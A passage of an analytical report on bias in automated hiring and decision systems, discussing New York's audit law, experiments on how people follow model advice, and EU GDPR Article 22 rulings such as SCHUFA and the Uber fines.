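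### What the records leave open

Apart from education level, the data contain nothing on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so the women in any of these comparisons may have been better or worse suited to the jobs than the men. The data also can't separate the platform's effect on a gap from the analyst's. Even when women's share drops between the search results and the shortlist, TalentClue may have contributed, because it ranks the profiles and an analyst may not read to the end of the list.

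Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts match candidates to vacancies. But the paper also suggests that shortlisting rates fell because applications increased, so candidates may have influenced which vacancies they were considered for.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. But it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves at most 17,000 of the 497,000 entries without a gender. It puts the non-EU group at 242 and reports that 0.077% of them went forward to an employer, which is less than one person. Some figures may count people while others count entries. The paper treats its findings on origin and on non-binary candidates as only indicative. Non-binary candidates had 285 entries, and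 about 10 of those reached a shortlist. At the men's rate, 34 would have.

The paper's main recommendation is continuous evaluation, in which an organisation tracks fairness measures while a system runs instead of waiting for the next audit. The author, Galdón-Clavell, has a commercial interest in this, having founded and run the auditing company Eticas, because the paper suggests that independent providers could supply the monitoring. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to help employers comply with New York City's audit law.

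### New York's yearly audits

That law is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took practical effect in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates disparate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio.

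In the city's worked example, a résumé screener has a ratio of 0.98 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial group, but 0.79 for Native American women, a lower figure that appears only when sex and race are combined. Such figures can be fragile. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Under the New York rules, auditors count who moves forward after the tool is used, not who gets hired. Applied to shortlisting in 2017, the rules would probably have produced a ratio of about 0.7, so Galdón-Clavell goes too far in claiming that an audit of this kind would have found Barcelona's process non-discriminatory. But the rules don't require separate figures for full-time or mid-salary jobs, or for age, so an audit in 2022 could easily have missed the gaps that remained there. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*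 (2024) notes that the rules also leave open whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process.

A tool can fall outside the law if people keep enough discretion over the decision. The rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a search through registered jobseekers, like Barcelona's, might not be covered.

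This makes compliance hard to measure. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. A missing report does not prove a breach, since the employer may have no such tool or have decided that the law does not cover it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

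Employers may also hold back bad results. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A published ratio could help someone sue the employer, while the city's fines start at no more than $500.

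*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger set of 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The 386 ratios in the smaller set came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If 9 low ratios in 386 is typical and low ratios are scattered at random, about half of all reports would contain at least one, so the two results may be consistent.

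Missing data make the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of 20 more applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120 = 37.5% and the ratio 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under similarly extreme assumptions. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

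An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. One employer's gap can then disappear in the total, much as the gap in full-time jobs did in Barcelona. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

The city did little to check any of this at first. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a New York State Comptroller review of enforcement up to June 2025. City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale, another law firm, tells clients in *Don't Try This in New York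 City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

### Using totals to decide which files to open

An organisation could combine totals with case-by-case review by measuring selection rates at every stage, then reading files from the stage where a gap appears. The ratio for a whole process is the product of the ratios at its stages, so small gaps can add up. In this invented example, every stage passes the four-fifths rule but the process as a whole does not:

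| Step | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the candidate | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Analyst shortlists a returned candidate | 17% | 20% | 0.85 |
| Employer hires a shortlisted candidate | 9% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 0.69% | 1.00% | 0.69 |

The Dutch student-grant checks are good evidence for this approach, because separate figures for each step showed that most of the disparity came from the manual selection. The first row is unavailable for Barcelona because the agency doesn't record whom the search leaves out.

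The evidence for measuring continuously is weaker. Barcelona's gap changed a great deal over five years, so a single audit would soon have been out of date. But these figures are yearly, and a careful annual audit would have found the same trend. New York's experience suggests, however, that yearly audits can be irregular. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. More frequent checks could catch a sudden change sooner, for example after a software update, but they produce more false alarms. An agency that tests for a gap every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if it treats everyone alike.

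Reading a random sample of rejected candidates helps an agency estimate how many suitable people a search missed, which it can't learn from the shortlist or the selection rates. Suppose a search leaves out 20,000 profiles, and a second analyst reads 400 of them at random and judges 20 to be suitable. That 5% rate suggests the search missed about 1,000 suitable people, or roughly 600 to 1,400 allowing for chance. If most of the 20 were women, the agency would have reason to review its keywords. As with DWP's control cases, the second analyst should not know which profiles come from the sample.

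Random samples are good for estimating how common a mistake is but poor at finding the people affected. Reviewing the 400 profiles would identify only 20 of the 1,000 people affected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, by the independent researcher Jay Barach, directly compares random review with its own method. Reviewing 5% of decisions at random found 6% of the applicants whom a model had rejected because of a protected characteristic, while the paper's method found 55%.

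That method uses counterfactual tests to trace a group disparity to particular decisions. The auditor gives each applicant the protected characteristics and listed proxies of the better-treated group, then reruns the model:

shift = original score − new score

A negative shift means these characteristics lowered the score. An applicant counts as harmed if the model rejects the original record but accepts the altered one. One woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, which turned a rejection into an acceptance. The average shift was +7.5 points for men and −8.0 for women. A reviewer would start with the largest shifts.

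The 55% figure comes from US census records, with a high income standing in for a successful application. The test is partly circular, because the same rescoring that ranks the decisions also defines who was harmed. Barach also built the model and gave it sex, race and age as inputs, which a real employer would probably leave out. Without those inputs, the method depends on the auditor knowing which others are proxies for them. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio for women only from 0.08 to 0.45, because education and working hours still accounted for part of the gap.

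Barcelona Activa could use all three techniques if it saved its searches. Suppose its monthly figures showed that women were half of the registered waiting staff but a tenth of those the search returned. An employee could open a few of the saved searches, notice that they all used *camarero*, run them again with both *camarero* and *camarera*, and see which women had been missing. If the gap appeared at stage 6 instead, where there is no search to run again, the agency could give several analysts copies of the same profiles, changing only the candidate's sex, and compare their shortlists.

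## Experiments on people who decide with a model's advice

Researchers could not tell from the Barcelona records how much of a gap came from the search software and how much from the analysts who used it. They can separate the two in an experiment, because they control the advice and randomly choose who sees it. In four recent experiments, the influence of the advice ranged from very strong to undetectable.

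The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice that would have improved a decision. An employer who guards only against automation bias might add a human reviewer who overrules a fair model in favour of applicants who resemble the reviewer.

### Professionals with a fair model, a discriminatory one or none

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether experienced staff correct a discriminatory model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited more than 500 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 units (about €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how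 much to pay back.

The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. A third of the participants had advice from a fair model, a third had advice from a generic one, and the rest had none. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic and one overall. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. The researchers told those with advice in advance which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

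Participants followed the generic and fair models equally, but neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by following the advice. Lenders without advice chose applicants who repaid 109 units on average, no better than a random draw. Applicants recommended by the generic model repaid 120 units and those recommended by the fair model repaid 115, but lenders who saw this advice got back only 110 and 107, respectively. The models were trained on the same people they graded, so their advice may have been better than a bank could expect for new customers. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

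The advice still affected which groups participants chose. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

The longer official report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives more qualified detailed results, in which the swing against women appears among male participants. It is also inconsistent about nationality, describing a larger effect on Italian participants in one passage and on Germans in a later one.

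People can follow a model's advice too rarely to benefit from it, yet often enough to change the balance between groups. Suppose participants make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and without advice they pick the woman 520 times. A model recommends the man in 800 of these pairs and the woman in 200. If participants follow it blindly in 10% of cases and otherwise choose as before, they pick the woman 0.9 × 520 + 0.1 × 200 = 488 times, which turns a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men. Lenders who followed the generic model to the same extent would gain about one unit per loan, too little to detect in groups of this size.

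Nobody could notice a change this small in their own choices, because someone choosing from six of these pairs would pick 2.9 women on average instead of 3.1.

### Company norms and missing feedback

After the task, participants rated the discriminatory and fair models equally fair, although the researchers had told each participant which model they had. They may not have understood the explanation or may have thought it acceptable for a model to use gender and nationality. Participants who said they had relied on the model were no more likely than others to have followed it.

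The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. These interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it had fitted company policy.

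Interviewees believed they could judge an individual case better than a model, especially soft qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. But they said they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the model's had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model. With only thirteen volunteers, the interviews can't show how common these views are. The lack of feedback is still a serious problem, because staff who never learn how their choices turned out cannot tell a good override from a bad one.

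### Recommendations among equally qualified candidates

People followed recommendations much more closely in a 2025 University of Washington experiment, which Wilson, Sim and colleagues describe in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel and had usable data from 528. Participants chose candidates for 16 jobs. The jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the university's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

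For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men whose work histories other people had rated about equally good. Their names and memberships in student and heritage organisations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any response that selected him.

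Participants filled the first vacancy without advice. They then filled three more with simulated AI recommendations that were, in random order, neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the rate at which three real language models had ranked White candidates at the top. With the severe bias, the system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the others.

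| Recommendations for high-status jobs | How often they favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

Favouring White candidates here means picking two of them and one from the other group, so the 90% figure makes the effect on individual candidates look larger than it was. It implies that a White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified candidate from the other group about 55%. The disparate impact ratio is still only 0.58, far below the four-fifths (0.8) mark. The moderate bias, which came from real models, gives a ratio of about 0.71.

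No single choice was a mistake, because all four candidates could do the job. A supervisor who checked one vacancy would find three suitable people on the interview list. The discrimination exists only in the total over many vacancies.

This design also made the recommendations easy to follow, because when candidates were equally good, participants could accept a recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would follow a biased recommendation when another candidate was clearly better. Participants also believed that the researchers wanted to compare AI recommendations with people's choices and see whether the recommendations saved time, which may have encouraged agreement. Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 of 2,300 responses, after dropping 345 that included the unqualified candidate and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations.

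Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers sometimes use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant.

Participants who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them were only partly protected from bias in them. Their choices shifted by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about status, but by 49% when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious. If so, people may resist a bias they have learned to expect but fail to notice an unfamiliar one. However, this analysis was exploratory, and nobody asked participants whether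 they had seen a racial pattern.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

Researchers can't ethically give real applicants falsely low scores to see whether staff follow them. A software fault in Allegheny County had created such a test by accident. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found an ethical way to test this deliberately, using two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about individuals.

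The experiment took place at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions round, when applicants no longer had to submit standardised test scores. The researchers built two models from the university's past decisions, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

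The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. If officers were relying heavily on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. The difference in admission rates was 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This difference did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores, and there was no clear effect among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

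Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. But only about 4% of applicants shown their lower score got in, so a rise of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. If the true effect were 0.42 percentage points, about 30 of the roughly 7,150 applicants shown their lower score would otherwise have been admitted.

The experiment also can't show whether officers ignored the score or gave it some weight but discounted small differences. Higher-scoring applicants got in more often, but that would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, because the models predicted the university's decisions.

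The most important limit for the question of discrimination is that both models learned from the same university's past decisions. If those decisions had undervalued applicants from poorer schools, both models could have given such applicants low scores. The experiment would then compare one low score with another and could not show whether officers had accepted the shared bias. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the models were fair. Their result therefore does not contradict the résumé experiment, in which the advice itself differed by race.

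### Charts that show a model's bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide more fairly when they can see how biased a model is. The researchers recruited 48 Americans with no expertise in parole, divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Participants read profiles based on Florida court records and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers had altered the records so that each criminal history appeared equally often with each race and sex.

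Every participant made decisions in three conditions: without advice, with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how much the model supposedly disadvantaged one racial group, and which characteristics contributed to this. Its measure compared how often predictions of reoffending came true:

bias = share of such predictions that were correct for White candidates − the same share for Black candidates

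If 70% of these predictions were correct for White candidates and 50% for Black candidates, the bias would be 20 percentage points. The recommendations were right half the time and did not come from a real model. The researchers generated the figures in the charts at random.

Participants agreed with the recommendations 58.9% of the time without charts and 56.6% with them, which was not a significant difference. The charts could still have changed which recommendations people accepted. For example, someone who saw that a model was too harsh on Black candidates might reject more of its denials for them and accept more of its denials for White candidates, leaving the overall rate of agreement unchanged.

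Daish and colleagues do report fairer decisions. For each participant, they calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without advice to 11.1 with advice and charts. But participants made 8 decisions without advice, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. A participant who correctly judges three of four White candidates and two of four Black candidates has a gap of 25 points, even if they treat everyone alike.

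The last column below shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if every decision had a 60% chance of being right, which is close to participants' accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap, in percentage points | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

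Chance could therefore explain the whole decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but the reported gaps follow the chance figures closely. Giving people the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

They also report that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The same difficulty probably affects this result. Half of the candidates in each condition had reoffended, and participants without advice were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The average per person can still be 45% if some participants denied parole rarely or never in their eight cases and the calculation gave them a low share.

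The charts were also hard to use. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they rated the system with charts as less usable than the one without. Some people who misread which group a chart shows at a disadvantage may correct in the wrong direction.

### What information about groups could change

Two of the experiments gave participants information about groups. The Joint Research Centre described its models in advance, and Daish and colleagues showed a chart with each case in their parole study. Neither experiment gives good evidence that this information changed how far people followed the advice. In the parole study, the information also could not help participants get a case right, because the charts were unrelated to the recommendations' accuracy.

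Both kinds of information described the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. That might work better, since people would learn what they had done, but none of the four experiments tested it. A monthly report on one caseworker would mostly show chance differences, and a caseworker who tried to correct them might create a disparity where none had existed. Figures for a whole team would be more reliable, but each member could assume that someone else had caused a disparity.

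A report would also need to say where a gap in refusals arises and which cases to recheck, such as refusals based on time at an address. A caseworker told only that the office refuses more minority applicants could approve the next few regardless of the evidence in their files.

### Why people followed some advice more than other advice

We can roughly compare three of the results by estimating the share of cases in which people follow the advice blindly. If we assume they agree with it half the time by chance in the other cases, that share is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 10% at 55% agreement and 80% at 90% agreement.

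| Experiment | Who decided | What they saw | Share following blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and banking professionals | Grades for each characteristic and overall | 10% for the strongest advice |
| Wilson and colleagues | Members of the public | Recommended candidates | 70–81% under severe bias |
| Lee and colleagues | Admissions officers | A score from 1 to 10 | Not comparable, no clear effect |
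| Daish and colleagues | Members of the public | A recommendation to grant or deny | 18%, or 13% with charts |

Expertise doesn't explain these differences well. The two groups of professionals were hard to influence, but so were the members of the public in the parole study. In the résumé experiment, people with hiring experience were no better than others at resisting the recommendations. The admissions officers were doing their usual work. In the Joint Research Centre's study, however, the hiring professionals predicted how well strangers would add up numbers, and the banking professionals predicted how much strangers would repay from a small experimental loan, so their experience may have been of little use.

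Time pressure could make people rely on advice, but none of the experiments varied the time available, so they can't show how the same people would decide under a heavier workload. Four minutes for five résumés is short, but participants in the parole study also worked quickly, and they followed the advice much less. They averaged about an hour for 56 decisions and several questionnaires, or roughly a minute a case. The admissions officers were busy too, because applications had risen.

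Only the admissions officers made decisions with serious consequences. This might explain why they were careful, but not why the two groups from the public behaved so differently, since nobody's job or freedom depended on either group's decisions. The Joint Research Centre's participants had a small amount of money at stake and still rejected advice that would have earned them more.

The results fit better with differences in how researchers presented the advice and what other information people had. The résumé experiment gave participants four equally good candidates and marked two as recommended. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the two applicants in a pair usually differed, and participants had stated their own preferences just before choosing. Parole profiles included a criminal history that people could interpret themselves. Admissions officers had essays and letters of recommendation,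 and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, without a recommendation or cutoff.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments differed in many ways. Researchers could test it by giving the same recruiters both equal and unequal candidates, and by showing the same model's output sometimes as a score and sometimes as a recommendation. If the explanation is right, a biased model would influence close cases most. An office that sends only borderline files to its staff would then be relying on human judgement where people are most likely to accept the model's answer.

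People may also resist a model's advice without correcting its errors. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. An office could therefore record many overrides and still let most of the model's worst errors through.

### Following advice and noticing a pattern

All four experiments measured whether people's decisions changed with the advice, but none tested whether people could discover a group-level pattern for themselves. The fairness ratings in the Joint Research Centre's study come closest to such a test, but participants had already been told which model they had. Daish and colleagues tested whether people could read a chart that explicitly showed the bias. Wilson and colleagues asked about the quality and importance of the recommendations, and Lee and colleagues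 examined only admissions.

Participants in the résumé experiment had little chance of noticing the bias, because each saw its severe form for only one vacancy. If a fair system picked two of four equally qualified candidates at random, two of them White, it would pick both White candidates one time in six, so a single such result isn't enough to show bias. A recruiter who saw it for five vacancies in a row would have good reason to be suspicious, since the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 7,776. The moderate bias would be harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a recruiter would need to record the recommendations for about 30 vacancies and think to sort them by race.

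Noticing a model's bias may strongly affect how much people rely on its advice. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people assessed German and Turkish job candidates with biased advice. Those who noticed the bias relied on the advice less, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the result does not show that pointing out the bias would lead others to do the same. To test this, researchers could give reviewers a long run of cases with advice from a biased model, show a random half of the reviewers the running totals by group, and periodically ask all the reviewers which group they think the model favours.

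## When the law treats a decision as made by a person

EU law is stricter about decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so European courts and regulators have to judge how much a person contributed. An organisation can therefore change its legal duties by adding a reviewer, or by arguing that the decision happened at another step.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

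The main provision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to avoid any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as creditworthiness. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

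*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. The modern rule against fully automated decisions has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

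Under 2017 guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a reviewer who approves every score as a formality does not take a decision outside Article 22, even though a literal reading of "solely" would let any human contribution do so. Davis and Schwemer (2023) point out in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that organisations can still easily avoid the rule by giving a person some discretion over the last step and leaving the rest to software.

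Article 22 applies to the invented benefit office's payments but probably not to its refusals. Software alone pays 880 households a month, so those decisions are solely automated, and the office would need a statute or another exception to allow them. Caseworkers read the files of the 30 applicants they refuse, although the model determined who was at risk of refusal.

### SCHUFA: a score that counts as the decision

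SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

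The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision (case C-634/21).

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling. The score also affected borrowers, since the Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused a consumer loan in almost every case where it was too low.

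The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to. The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

Before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer had argued for a similarly broad reading that would also cover recommendations. They acknowledge the objection that the word "solely" becomes unnecessary if every recommendation is a decision. The Court of Justice partly avoided this problem, because Article 22 does not cover a score to which a lender gives little weight.

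It can be hard to tell how much weight a lender gives a score. If a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the scores, or they may be responding to the same missed payments in the applicants' bank statements. The college admissions experiment separated these explanations by randomly choosing which of two scores officers saw, but a court will rarely have such good evidence. The European experiment with hiring and banking professionals suggested that a model can also change how groups fare even when no one draws strongly on it.

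The ruling places duties on SCHUFA, which sees more than any one lender because it sends scores to many lenders, while each lender has only its own applicants. But those duties mainly concern the individual. According to Rijo, the same court ruled in another case in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any claim of trade secrecy to an authority or court instead of simply refusing to answer. Someone in OQ's position could use such an explanation to find a wrong entry, but not to learn whether the score underestimates how well people from her neighbourhood repay.

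### Uber: no review, and review that did not count

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

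Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers when it detected possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour that raised the fare, or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended. The authority found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these cases in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority's finding was not that Uber's staff had reviewed them badly. Uber disputes part of this. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also said that low ratings led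 it to deactivate only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

*Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), an analysis by the vendor Kaamel, notes that the authority had published only an announcement, not its full decision, so outsiders could not weigh the evidence on permanent deactivations. In October 2026 the EDPB reported that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court had issued a final ruling.

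In an earlier case, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided on 4 April 2023, Uber's staff did take part in the decisions to remove drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

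For three of the drivers, the court held the decision was still solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver had a personal interview before losing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal judges overturned the lower court on this point and found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

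A written protocol and two employees were therefore not enough without evidence of what the employees had contributed. The interview was good evidence because it could have brought out facts the software lacked, though an interviewer can confirm the software's finding regardless of what the interviewee says.

A single file rarely shows whether the reviewer actually assessed the case. Suppose reviewers confirm 980 of 1,000 fraud flags. The software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving nearly every flag without checking it. To find out, the company could mix in 50 ordinary accounts labelled as suspicious, without blocking any of them. If the reviewers confirm 49 of these, their review is close to worthless, but if they clear 45, their agreement with the software's own flags is much stronger evidence that those flags are correct.

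The Dutch authority has moved towards a test of this kind. In a draft opened for consultation in March 2025, it argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must do so when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). An organisation that never counts how often its reviewers overrule the algorithm would struggle to show that they use this authority.

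### Five complications in processes with several stages

The Uber fine concerned a simple process in which software raised a flag and blocked the account. Most decision processes in courts, hospitals and benefit offices have more steps. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five complications in applying Article 22 to such processes.

A decision process may have adequate human input overall even if some people's cases get none. In the American care programme, doctors considered patients in the middle band of scores, but nobody considered those below the 55th percentile. The hospital system could still truthfully have said that doctors took part in selection.

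It may also be unclear which step counts as the decision. In the Dutch student-grant checks, a court that looked only at the last step would find a person deciding on evidence about one student, but most of the disparity arose earlier, when staff chose whom to investigate. SCHUFA allows a court to consider earlier steps, but a person also made that choice, so Article 22 might not have applied to it.

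It also matters whether an effect has to happen or only be possible. At the invented office, a flag puts 120 applicants a month at risk of refusal, but 90 of them eventually get the money. The flag is significant for all 120 if possible effects count. If only actual effects count, it is clearly significant for the 30 who are refused, but the office could argue that the delay is too minor to be significant for the other 90.

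Small decisions can also add up. In a collective claim recorded in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber's automated allocation of rides breaches Article 22 because it directly determines drivers' access to income. Someone who examined each allocation separately would see only the trivial loss of one €12 ride, but a driver who gets 18 such rides a day instead of 20 loses €24 a day, or €6,000 over 250 working days.

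An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before a person is involved. If the search software in Barcelona leaves out a woman because her profile says *camarera*, the analyst can't put her on the shortlist, however carefully they read the other profiles.

The last complication is that focusing on the final step can hide the importance of earlier steps, even when those steps rule nothing out. A caseworker who reads the summary "resigned in March" can still pay the grant, but the summary has left out the fact that might have persuaded them to. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five complications. She gives the example of software that estimates how much a person is willing to pay. Its estimates can inform human decisions about insurance, housing or credit without Article 22 applying.

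Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can turn this into clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic processes. The SCHUFA judgment partly supports their view. It settled where the decision lay in one common arrangement, but lawyers must still argue over how strongly each organisation relies on a score.

### Newer rules in Britain, California and the EU

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether it had any, the organisation must consider how far profiling produced the outcome. People must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have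 a human intervene. Human review therefore often happens only after the decision is made, and only if the person affected asks for it.

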